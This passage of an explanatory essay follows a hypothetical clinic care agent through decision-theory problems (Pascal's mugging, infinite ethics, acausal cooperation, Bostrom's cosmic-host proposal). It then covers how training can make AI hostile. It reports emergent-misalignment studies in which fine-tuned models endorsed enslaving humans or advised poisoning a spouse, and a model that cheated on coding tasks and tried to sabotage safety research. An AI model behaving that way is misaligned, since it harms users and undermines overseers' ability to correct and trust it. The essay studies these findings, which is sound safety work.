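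Yudkowsky objected that such a penalty could also suppress hypotheses that deserve attention. Suppose ash from the clinic's generator really would poison $10^{12}$ descendants. The agent would need evidence about a trillion times stronger than it would without the penalty to consider this as likely as not.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The first argument works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, because with 3↑↑↑↑3 victims even a minute difference would decide the choice.

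The problem can also arise without any appeal to magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and argues from plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that an everyday action changes it. A care agent could work out the same argument by itself.

### Infinite totals

If the universe contains infinitely many happy beings, total welfare is infinite whether or not the agent vaccinates a town of 1,000 people. An agent that compares totals would therefore have no reason to prefer vaccinating the town to burning the vaccines. Bostrom examined this problem in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), and Tarsney and Wilkinson call it "infinitarian paralysis" in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (2022).

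The natural fix is to compare only what differs between the options, which is also why Clara didn't affect the clinic's decision. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that many ways of extending additive views to infinite worlds support this approach. When an agent can affect only a finite part of the universe, it can reason as if only that part existed, and vaccinating the town is again better by 1,000 people.

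They also point out that in some improbable physical scenarios, actions have infinite predictable effects. If the agent gives such a scenario a probability of $10^{-30}$, the expected gain is still infinite and outweighs every finite good. The expected gain would also be infinite at a probability of one half, so simply multiplying probability by value gives the agent no reason to prefer the likelier of two infinite gains.

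Joe Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* argues that being willing to pursue infinite outcomes doesn't help much, because the hard part is ranking them. In a hypothetical hospital with infinitely many rooms, every tenth patient is well and the rest are ill. In a second hospital, nine patients in ten are well. Each hospital has infinitely many well patients and infinitely many ill ones, so the staff could turn one arrangement into the other by moving people between rooms. If moving people doesn't change how good an outcome is, the hospitals are equally good, although almost anyone would rather build the second. A rule that counts patients in order of room number ranks the second hospital higher, but it makes the value of the outcome depend on who is in which room.

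### Limits on concern and their costs

Designers can put a ceiling on utility. Suppose helping $N$ beings is worth

$$V(N) = \frac{N}{N + 10{,}000}$$

which never reaches 1. Vaccinating 1,000 people is then worth about 0.091, while a one-in-a-million chance of helping any number is worth less than 0.000001. The agent vaccinates the town and ignores the mugger. But it would also choose the vaccines over a 9% chance of helping a trillion beings, which is worth just under 0.09.

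A ceiling on the welfare of the whole universe has stranger effects. If $10^{12}$ beings elsewhere are already doing well, vaccinating 1,000 more adds only about $10^{-17}$. If those beings don't exist, the vaccines add 0.091. Even if the agent gives that possibility a one-in-a-million chance, it contributes about $10^{-7}$ to the vaccines' expected value, ten billion times as much as the likely case does. The agent would therefore plan almost entirely for the unlikely case that those beings don't exist. Applying the ceiling to the difference each decision makes avoids this, although the agent would still barely distinguish between saving a billion people and a trillion.

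Discounting by time does not protect against Bostrom's mugger, who promises to pay tomorrow. It can also make remote beings matter more. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) warns about exponential discounts that extend into the past. At 1% a year, an event 5,000 years ago would count about $4 \times 10^{21}$ times as much as the same event today. An agent that saw even a tiny chance of influencing that period, perhaps because it might be living in a simulation that ran then, could become obsessed with it. Bostrom suggests a discount that levels off.

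The agent could also treat very small probabilities as zero. With a cutoff at one in 100,000, it would ignore both the mugger and the visitor's project. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) defends this approach by arguing that some probabilities are so small that they violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but acknowledges that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. But ignored risks can add up. Suppose a drug kills one patient in a million and copies of the agent give it to five million people. Every copy ignores the risk, and about five patients die. The designers could apply the cutoff to all the copies' decisions together, but then whether the agent ignored a risk would depend on which decisions they grouped.

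Some philosophers think the agent should accept the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to avoid. An agent that is certain to help 1,000 people could instead take a 99.9% chance of helping 10,000, which looks like an improvement. It could then repeat the swap, each time reducing the current chance of success by 0.1% and multiplying the number of people by ten. After about 13,800 swaps, the chance of success is one in a million and the number of people is astronomical. If every swap improves the prospect, and a chain of improvements always leads to something better than the starting point, the one-in-a-million chance is better than the certainty.

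Anyone who rejects that conclusion must hold either that at least one swap wasn't an improvement, however many more people it would help, or that a chain of improvements can lead to something that isn't better. Beckstead and Thomas call the first position timid, and they call accepting the long shot reckless.

Accepting it still may not give the agent an answer. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined, as it is in the Pasadena game. In that game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss $n$, the payoff is $2^n/n$, as a gain when $n$ is odd and a loss when it is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

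$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots$$

which adds up to about 0.69 in this order, but can add up to any number at all in another. Wilkinson proposes an extension of expected value theory to handle such cases, and also finds in them an unexpected argument for risk aversion.

Timidity seems the safer fault for a care agent, because its designers can check whether it vaccinated the town but not whether a probability of $10^{-16}$ is correct. The drawback is that a timid agent passes up small but real chances to help very large populations.

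### Cooperating with agents nobody can reach

In all of these gambles, the agent might affect the beings it cares about. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would cause, so beings it can't affect make no difference to its choice if its objective is additive. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by how good an outcome it would expect if it learned that it had chosen that action. Its choice can then be evidence about what similar agents choose elsewhere.

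Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that this gives such agents a reason to serve one another's values. Suppose the clinic's agent now looks after a planet where little suffering remains, and cares only about reducing suffering, wherever in the universe it occurs. An agent called the Curator runs a planet in a galaxy that no signal will ever reach. The Curator cares only about art, and its planet has plenty of art and many people in pain. Each agent can use its spare resources on its own goal, which gains it 1, or on the other's goal, which gains the other 100. The table gives the clinic agent's payoff first.

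| | Curator relieves pain | Curator makes more art |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic agent makes art** | 100, 100 | 0, 101 |
| **Clinic agent relieves pain** | 101, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the Curator does, the clinic agent gets 1 more by relieving pain, so under causal decision theory it never makes art. If both agents reason this way, each gets 1 instead of 100.

Now let $q$ be the probability that the Curator helps if the clinic agent helps, and $r$ the probability that it helps if the clinic agent doesn't. Under evidential decision theory, the clinic agent makes art when

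$$100q > 100r + 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q - r > 0.01$$

A link of just over one percentage point between their choices is therefore enough. The clinic agent would spend resources on music and paintings it does not value, because doing so is evidence that the Curator is relieving pain.

Oesterheld expects most links between individual agents' decisions to be weak but thinks the number of agents makes up for this. If an agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion similar agents cooperates by one percentage point, it can expect 10 million more cooperators. He distinguishes this from Pascal's mugging, where the promised reward almost certainly never arrives. With a billion largely independent small chances, it is almost certain that some agents will help.

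He concludes that all such agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Each agent should help even cooperators who can't help it in return, because its choice is also evidence about whether others who can help it will do so. This cooperation requires agents that care about what happens far away. If the clinic agent cared only about its own planet, nothing the Curator did would benefit it.

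### Is the correlation real?

Many philosophers reject the evidential step. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of respondents gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% gave the evidential one. Decision theorists were especially likely to favour the causal answer.

A common objection to treating one's own choices as evidence uses an imaginary gene that causes both throat abscesses and a taste for chewing gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing lowers the death rate in both groups, but chewers die more often overall because more of them have the gene. An agent that naively treated its choice as evidence would refuse the gum because chewing would suggest that it has the gene.

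Oesterheld replies that the gene influences the choice, whereas the clinic agent and the Curator are linked because they reason alike. Some decision theories recommend both chewing gum and cooperating. He adds that even evidential decision theory may recommend gum, because someone who decides by studying these figures learns little about whether a gene gave them a craving.

Oesterheld argues that agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory. This is his answer to the objection that the clinic agent correlates only with near-copies, which already share its values and so have nothing to trade. Some agents might also do the opposite of whatever the clinic agent does, so that cooperating makes them less likely to help. He thinks this is rare, since learning that one agent cooperated should normally raise one's estimate of how many others do. It is also mathematically limited,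 because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

An agent can lose its reason to cooperate by learning what others will do. In one example, 20 people each choose between taking $5 and giving every other player $2. If everyone gives, each gets $38, but if everyone takes, each gets $5. A reliable postal worker then tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will take the money. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she takes the money too, unless she had already committed to giving. The argument for cooperating therefore applies best to beings the agent knows least about.

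That makes $q - r$ very hard to estimate. A value of 0.02 justifies giving up the agent's own goal and a value of 0.005 doesn't, but nobody has measured how any AI's choices correlate with an alien's. The agent also has to guess what distant agents want, and Oesterheld claims only weak evidence about that. If each agent has a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly and gains nothing otherwise, each agent's expected gain falls from 100 to 20, and the required value of $q - r$ rises to 0.05.

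An agent built on causal decision theory could still engage in some such cooperation. If it expected someone to copy it tomorrow, it would have a reason to commit today to cooperating with the copies, because its decision would cause theirs. The commitment wouldn't extend to the Curator, which already exists and isn't a copy.

Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on it from 2017 to 2025 but says the topic is not one of the centre's current research priorities.

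### Paying unseen superintelligences

Bostrom's *Hail Mary* paper proposes this kind of cooperation as a fallback in case designers can't specify human values in time. The designers would give their AI a goal that other superintelligences could satisfy with few resources, hoping that some would do so in exchange for the AI treating people well.

In the main version, the AI wants other superintelligences to build a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. Bostrom calls this a porous value because it extends over a huge region but uses up very little of it. When the AI's main goal has a utility $U_1$ of zero or more, its total utility is

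$$U = U_1(1 + \gamma U_2) + \varepsilon U_2$$

where $U_2$, between 0 and 1, might be the fraction of alien AIs that have built the cookie. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much cookies matter, and the tiny $\varepsilon$ keeps the AI interested in them even if $U_1$ is zero.

Suppose the designers try to make $U_1$ represent humanity's considered wishes but accidentally build an AI that wants paperclips. It controls $10^{11}$ galaxies, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. Persuading 1% of alien AIs to build cookies would multiply its utility by about 1.001, so it would give up to $10^8$ galaxies to persuade them. (Bostrom's figure is $10^9$, which would require $\gamma = 1$.) To make the trade, the AI works out what the alien AIs would want in exchange and does it locally.

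Bostrom then supposes that the aliens capture 1% of the gain, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values make up 1% of their decision-making power. That would still leave 100 galaxies for people, or 1,000 on his figure. The AI could also help people on Earth better than the aliens could, because it would know about those people individually.

The plan fails if there are no superintelligences to trade with, and it can also fail if they are too rare. Suppose $U_2$ measures the fraction of Hubble volumes, regions about the size of the observable universe, that contain a cookie. If only one in $10^{200}$ contains a superintelligence, trade can barely change $U_2$, and the AI keeps making paperclips. Having $U_2$ measure the fraction of superintelligences that build cookies fixes this, but it lets an alien AI gain influence by copying itself. Bostrom would count only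 superintelligences that arose independently, although this gives an alien AI a reason to stop others from arising. If the AI wrongly believes that trading partners exist, it could give up galaxies for cookies that nobody builds.

Trade could also break down if there were too many partners. If other AIs wanted the same cookie, the aliens might build it anyway, and the paperclip AI could get it without doing anything in return. Bostrom suggests that the paperclip AI should count only cookies built specifically to trade with it.

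Hostile partners are a more serious danger. Bostrom argues that adding a neutral goal risks nothing worse than diluting the value of the future, but the aliens' requests could still be harmful. An alien AI that wanted people to suffer could gain influence by offering the same cookie, even without extortion. The best protection would be to trade only with AIs that have human-friendly values, but Bostrom thinks that would be very hard to program. He suggests selecting AIs by how they originated, for example by favouring those modelled on brains if they seem more likely to be friendly, but nobody could check whether this worked.

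### Deferring to a cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that humanity should build a superintelligence that respects the norms of the "cosmic host", if the host's members share any. The cosmic host is whatever being or group of beings has preferences that dominate at the largest scale, such as advanced alien civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite. He compares respecting its norms to following the rules of a home you are visiting, even if they seem odd.

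Such an AI would try to work out the host's norms from its own understanding of ethics, physics and how advanced minds cooperate. It would act modestly, support cooperation if the host's members were in conflict, and pursue human goals only as far as the norms allowed. It would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

Bostrom gives both selfish and moral reasons for deferring to the host. The host might reward or punish us, and beings far wiser than humans may also know more about ethics. But we cannot ask them directly, and he admits that the host's members may disagree or be in open conflict. He suggests keeping resources in reserve until we learn more.

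If there is no host, the AI would be following its own guesses about imaginary beings. Its supervisors couldn't tell a correct inference from an invention, and either might cause its patients to lose their care. If the host exists but is indifferent or hostile to people, a more accurate inference could make the AI more dangerous. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that cosmic norms might give more powerful civilisations more votes, which would leave humans with very few.

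Unlike this proposal, his earlier one limits how much an AI would give up. With $\gamma = 0.1$, an AI whose main utility is proportional to the resources it keeps would never give up more than about 9% of them for cookies, because even a universe full of cookies would raise its utility by only a tenth. The clinic's agent would therefore keep at least 90 of its 100 units of medicine, whereas it could give up all 100 if it deferred completely to a cosmic host.

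## How concern for others turns into hostility

In those gambles and trades, the clinic's agent wanted distant beings to do well, and the danger was that it would neglect its patients for their sake. An agent with a negative caring weight wants someone to do badly. It might harm the patients in front of it or, if it ever gets the chance, Clara.

### Five reasons to leave Boris in pain

Suppose a nurse finds that the agent gave Boris no painkiller overnight. His pain is the same whatever the agent's reason, but that reason determines what would make the agent treat him.

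| Motive | Why Boris got no painkiller | What would change the agent's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | His welfare has a weight of zero, and the paperwork came first | Any small reward for treating him |
| Instrumental harm | It wants his bed, and discomfort will make him leave sooner | Another way to get a bed |
| Spite | It wants to stop him getting what he wants | Boris no longer wanting the painkiller |
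| Vengefulness | It believes he insulted a nurse | Learning that someone else did it |
| Sadism | It wants him to suffer | Nothing, as long as he can still suffer |

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé et al., 2023), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls an agent spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it has an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, meaning that it values the frustration for its own sake. Vengefulness is then a kind of spite that appears only when the agent thinks someone has wronged it or broken a norm. An agent that punishes people purely to deter future offences isn't spiteful by this definition.

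Sadism is an intrinsic preference for more suffering, including suffering that the agent thinks its victim deserves. Spite and sadism usually lead to the same actions, because nearly everyone wants not to suffer, but they can lead to opposite ones. Suppose Boris is in pain but refuses a sedative so that he can be awake for his daughter's visit. A purely spiteful agent would sedate him because he doesn't want it, even though this would relieve his pain, while a purely sadistic agent would respect his refusal because it keeps him in pain.

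### What a negative weight pays for

Suppose another agent runs a rival clinic across town. The first agent can use up 1 unit of its own medicine to spoil 3 units of the rival's. If it puts a weight of 1 on its own stock and $w$ on the rival's, spoiling the medicine changes its utility by

$$-1 + w(-3) = -1 - 3w$$

which is positive when $w$ is below −1/3. At a weight of −0.5 the agent gains 0.5 by spoiling the medicine, and at −0.2 it loses 0.4 and leaves the medicine alone.

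The agent with a weight of −0.2 is still hostile, but it would have to give up too much to harm the rival. If giving up 1 unit let it spoil 300 of the rival's, any weight below −1/300 would be enough for it to do so. A test in which an agent must give up a lot to cause harm can therefore pass one that would do a great deal of damage once it became more powerful and could cause harm while giving up little.

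Hostility also makes it harder to settle disputes. Suppose both clinics claim a delivery of 10 units. They can agree on a split or fight, which destroys 4 units and gives the remaining 6 to either side with equal probability. Fighting therefore brings each side 3 units on average. An agent accepts a share of $x$ units if

$$x + w(10 - x) \ge 3 + 3w$$

| Weight each agent puts on the other | Smallest share either will accept | Splits both will accept |
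|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Anything from 3–7 to 7–3 |
| −0.5 | 4.33 | Anything from 4.33–5.67 to 5.67–4.33 |
| −1 | 5 | 5–5 only |
| Below −1 | More than 5 | None |

If two agents each place a weight of −0.5 on the other's welfare, both still prefer an even split to a fight, but they can agree on far fewer splits. If each is unsure what the other will accept, they are more likely to demand too much and fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives this risk of conflict as one of two reasons to worry about spite in powerful AIs. The other is that a spiteful AI might harm others as an end in itself.

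### How selection can favour harm

A programming error could flip the sign of a weight, but training can also make an agent hostile when the code works exactly as its designers intended. Suppose developers train $n$ agents to run clinics and keep the ones with the highest score, where the score is an agent's own stock minus the average stock of the others. Using up 1 unit to spoil 3 units of one rival's medicine changes the score by

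$$-1 + \frac{3}{n-1}$$

| Agents in the group | Change in score | Weight the score gives each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 5 | −0.25 | −1/4 |
| 11 | −0.7 | −1/10 |

The last column follows from the definition of the score, because subtracting the others' average gives each rival a weight of $-1/(n-1)$. With four agents, the break-even point therefore matches the threshold of −1/3. This kind of selection favours spite in small groups but leaving individual rivals alone in larger ones.

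The incentive can remain even in large groups. If an agent could use 1 unit to foul a river that all the other clinics drink from, taking 3 units from each, the others' average would fall by 3 and the agent's score would rise by 2, whatever the group's size. The incentive can also remain if the developers keep only the agent with the most stock, the case the Center on Long-Term Risk describes. Suppose one agent has 10 units, its closest competitor has 11, and nine others have 5 each. If the agent uses 1 unit to spoil 3 of the competitor's, it wins with 9 units to the competitor's 8.

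None of this gives the agent a reason to harm Clara, who wasn't in the competition. An agent that learned to want more than the other clinics in its group would ignore her, but one that learned to want more than everyone else might not, and both would have earned the same scores in training. This kind of spite would reach distant strangers only if the agent generalised from its competitors to people who never competed with it. That could happen, but we can't infer it from the selection pressure alone.

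Agents can also benefit from being hostile when developers score them only on their own results. Suppose two agents both want the only ambulance. If one insists and the other yields, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. If both yield, they share it and get 3 each, and if both insist, they get 0. An agent that cares only about its own payoff yields to a rival that insists, because 1 is better than 0. But an agent that puts weight $w$ on its rival's payoff values yielding to that rival at $1 + 5w$. When $w$ is less than −0.2, this is worse than the 0 it gets by insisting, so it never yields. A rival that knows this does better by yielding, and the hostile agent gets 5.

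The Center on Long-Term Risk describes this as using spite as a commitment device. It works only if rivals can detect the hostility. In the mathematical models the Center cites, selection doesn't favour caring about others' payoffs, whether kindly or spitefully, when nobody can observe an agent's preferences. The strategy also fails when two such agents meet, because neither backs down and both get nothing.

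### Learning revenge from people

Agents that learn from people could become vengeful. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a review of psychological research that found people often take revenge without trying to deter anyone. In economic games, they punish partners they will never meet again. They choose punishments more to match the offence than to prevent another one. An AI trained to imitate such people could predict their choices well by valuing harm to wrongdoers.

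Suppose raters in the clinic subtract 20 points when an ordinary patient's welfare falls by 20, but add 5 points when the welfare of a patient who insulted a nurse falls by the same amount. An agent that fits caring weights to these scores gets 1 for ordinary patients and −0.25 for rude ones, which correctly measures the raters' attitudes. The insult reverses the sign of the patient's weight, as Ruth's switch from seeing Boris as a friend to seeing him as an enemy did for Boris, but here the reversal is part of the objective.

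To find out whether the raters want deterrence or revenge, the designers could ask them about an offender who is leaving tomorrow and whose punishment nobody will hear about. Punishing him can't deter anyone, so if the raters still add points for his pain, the agent is learning from a desire for revenge.

Vengefulness might extend to distant beings more easily than rivalry, because its targets don't have to compete with the agent for anything. An agent that had learned that offenders deserve pain might want to hurt people on another continent for breaking a rule it had read about. This is speculative, but the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that some human belief systems have condemned sinners to eternal torment, which goes far beyond any punishment that evolution would obviously have favoured.

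Training may also fail to remove excessive punishments because agents never carry them out. Suppose a group of agents cooperates because each would punish any cheater forever. Nobody cheats during training, so the punishment never harms anyone and selection can't make it milder. After deployment, one late delivery that looks like cheating could start a permanent feud.

People can also mistakenly give demonstrations that look hostile. Negotiators often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them, even when a deal could benefit both. An agent that learned from their bargaining might conclude that the other side's loss was itself the goal.

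### Hostile answers from language models

These routes to spite are theoretical, but experiments on language models suggest another way that training can produce hostility. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that had an undisclosed security flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, the resulting model sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. These included a claim that AIs should enslave humans, a stated wish that it could kill humans who were dangerous to it, and advice to a user who had had enough of her husband that she should poison him.

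Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Researchers at Imperial College London later reported a rate of 40% after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports.

The effect is real but varies by question. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that 7.5% of the model's answers to Betley's eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code. The gap was widest on questions about the model's wishes and what it would do as ruler of the world. On the question about the husband, it was only about two points on a 100-point alignment scale.

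Schreiber and Goldstein then trained 12 open models on the insecure code, most of them twice with different random seeds, and had them complete 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies in both runs. When a sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about hunting the betrayer down with a gun and making them beg for their life. This is the closest example of vengefulness in these studies, but it is a single completion that the researchers chose to illustrate their method.

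Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured hostility towards people separately from other faults. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and scored them on 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including anti-human sentiment. To allow for each model's starting point, they calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

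where $r$ is the rate of the behaviour. The average shift in anti-human sentiment ranged from 0 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.46 for Ministral-3-14B. A shift of 0.46 would take a model from a rate of 10% to about 51%. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the prompts themselves weren't responsible.

Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its overall decline may reflect a loss of competence. Qwen may have been unaffected because the fine-tuning method altered less of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its overall susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models fared worse. These results may be compatible, because Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends on models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model Domingues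 and colleagues tested had 70 billion.

Models with the same misalignment rate can also misbehave in different ways. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. The rate explained 79% of the variance in anti-human sentiment but only 28% of the variance in deception.

### Is it spite or a role?

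A hostile sentence doesn't show which of the five motives, if any, produced it. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's answer that killing dangerous humans would keep it safe gives an instrumental reason for harm. Its advice to poison the husband looks more like spite, because the poisoning would gain the model nothing. But a model imitating a film villain could have produced both answers.

Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, favours an explanation along these lines. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), he says fine-tuning changes the character of the assistant the model plays. Someone who secretly sabotages code but is kind and honest about everything else would be very odd, and few people like that appear in the model's training data. A generally malicious character fits the examples more easily. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, its model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt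 a "bad boy persona". Evans acknowledges that he has no full explanation.

If he is right, a model can become hostile without being rewarded for harming others, because its earlier training included stories and arguments that describe hostile characters. His team also trained a model on 90 harmless facts that together fit Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer. The model began to identify as Hitler and express his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the new data.

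A model that is playing a role can still do real harm. Evans describes a model at Anthropic that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research when the company used it on real code. The attempted sabotage is better evidence of danger than a remark about enslaving humanity, although the model might have attempted it as a means to some other goal.

### Thirty-six questionnaire items

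Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tried to produce hostile characters. Psychologists use "Dark Triad" for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for gain). The researchers trained models to give the highest-scoring answers on questionnaires that measure these traits. For example, the Machiavellian answer to "There is no excuse for lying to someone else" was to disagree strongly.

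The Machiavellian training set had only 36 items. The researchers used it, along with sets for the other traits and their opposites, on seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini version of each, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Eight versions of each gave 56 models in all. They then ran tests that were not part of the training data, five times per model. These are the averages before and after Machiavellian training:

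| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses harm that both moral rules and consequences count against | 22.3% | 54.0% |
| Endorses harm that breaks a moral rule but has better consequences | 49.6% | 71.2% |
| Self-serving lies, out of three opportunities | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| Empathy subscale on which enjoying others' pain lowers the score, from 1 to 5 | 4.64 | 2.39 |

The last row is the most relevant to sadism, because it includes pleasure at other people's suffering. But it records self-report questionnaire answers from models trained on questionnaires, which are weak evidence about what a model would do on a ward. Training on the opposite answers moved the models' Dark Triad scores in the opposite direction.

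The study's supplement also weakens the claim that 36 items were enough. It describes a system prompt, an instruction that accompanies the conversation, telling the models to simulate personality profiles and emulate the traits in question. Some of the change may therefore come from the models following that instruction to role-play. Lulla and colleagues also report that the trained models had become too prone to short answers to be much use for anything else.

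Many of these tests involved people outside the conversation, such as the user's husband, the imaginary victims in the moral dilemmas, and humanity in general in the questions about ruling the world. But none of the studies separately scored how a model treats people not yet born, beings it could never reach, or beings whose feelings it couldn't observe. The hostility towards "humans" in these answers might extend to Clara, or it might disappear when the model dealt with a particular stranger.

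### Changing the training

The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes removing the incentives for spite. Developers could select each agent on its own results instead of its rank, which would change the gain from spoiling a single rival's medicine from +2 to −1. They could also reward each agent for benefiting others. In the two-agent group, adding $k$ times the rival's stock to an agent's score changes the gain from spoiling that stock to $2 - 3k$, which is negative once $k$ exceeds 2/3.

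Developers could replace games in which one side must lose with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove contests like the one over the ambulance. They could filter out vengeful examples, tell people how to demonstrate good behaviour in disputes, and search for situations that provoke an agent into spiteful acts, then penalise those acts in training. These measures are limited because agents sometimes need to punish. An agent that never resisted bullies would give them its patients' medicine, so developers have to distinguish useful deterrence from a desire to hurt.

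For language models, the most practical remedy may be to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs with significant misalignment, developers could have stopped before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the intended skill. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after 8 of 40 steps and was still safe. But when the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping that much of the skill. The clinic's agent would also learn from medical data, so errors in that data could be harder to contain.

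Other remedies may hide the problem. Evans's team trained a model on mostly normal recipes, with poisonous ingredients only in the seafood dishes. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. Diluting the bad data with good data had confined the misalignment to conversations about the sea. His team saw similar results when it trained models on good examples afterwards, or used prompts that gave an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that the three methods his team tested also reduced the rate of bad answers when the trigger was present, so they do more than hide the problem.

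Better data at an earlier stage doesn't seem to protect a model either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models first trained on more text about well-behaved AI started out less misaligned, but narrow fine-tuning still made all four of its main models misaligned. A filter that examines one example at a time would have passed all 90 facts about Hitler.

### Doubts about whether this matters

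Reducing spite is most useful if developers otherwise fail to align their AI, because a fully aligned AI wouldn't be spiteful in any harmful way. But if they can't control an AI's main goal, they may not be able to control how spiteful it is. The Center on Long-Term Risk takes this objection seriously and says it isn't confident that its interventions would work.

An agent's early habits may shape its final goals. If so, removing spiteful games from early training might have a lasting effect, but only if researchers could predict which habits the games produce and how those habits develop into goals. Alternatively, early habits may hardly matter, and the agent's goals may depend on what the training rewards overall and what neural networks learn easily. In that case, a less hostile reward would help, unless training tends to produce agents that hide unrelated goals and behave well only to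 get through it.

Making an AI less spiteful could also backfire. A hostile AI might offer the clinic's agent worse terms if it knew the agent would never accept a loss to hurt it. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this effect is probably small, because other agents may not know how developers trained their opponent, or may already have committed to a strategy. It judges that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

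Selecting on absolute results is still worth doing where it takes little effort, because selecting on relative results creates an incentive to harm rivals. But it would not have prevented the hostile answers from GPT-4o, because that training involved no rival.

### Looking for hostility

A direct test would let an agent sacrifice something of its own to cause harm that brings it nothing. For example, it could secretly give up 1 unit of its stock to destroy 3 units belonging to a clinic it will never deal with again. An indifferent agent would refuse, and so would one that harms others only as a means. If the agent accepts, testers can estimate how much weight it gives to harming the clinic by increasing the amount it must give up. They can then see whether it accepts only when the victim has done something wrong, which would point to vengefulness, and whether it prefers causing pain to blocking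 a wish painlessly, which would point to sadism.

The questions should include topics close to the training data, since the seafood model behaved well until someone mentioned the sea. If a model gives a hostile answer once in 1,000 times, testers also need about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If the hostility needs a trigger, testers may miss it even after a million questions that don't include the trigger.

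Reading a model's reasoning can help, as it did when OpenAI's model wrote about its persona, but Evans warns that the reasoning doesn't always reveal the model's motives. Asking the model directly sometimes works too. Betley's insecure-code model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100 before the researchers had seen any of its hostile answers.

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. They can monitor, strengthen or weaken a persona vector, which is a pattern of activity associated with a trait such as maliciousness. They can also use activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Evans told Qureshi that these oracles have recovered information that models were hiding, but that they also produce made-up explanations. He is less hopeful that they could find a trigger that isn't active when they examine the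 model.

Warning signs of misalignment may appear even before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions at that stage and could use it to predict how aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. Developers might use such predictions to decide which questions to check first.

Testers would have to invent an opportunity for the agent to help or harm Clara. They could tell the agent that a courier will carry a parcel to her clinic, and let it choose between sending medicine, sending nothing, and paying 1 unit to have the courier spoil the medicine already there. An agent with a weight of zero would send nothing, and one that paid to spoil her medicine would show that it is hostile to her.

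## Keeping a specification error from producing astronomical suffering

Tests for hostility would miss an AI that harms distant beings without wanting to. In most of the routes to an s-risk that Sotala and Gloor attribute to a superintelligence, the AI causes suffering unintentionally, because its objective leaves some minds out or gets their welfare slightly wrong.

### Suffering as a by-product

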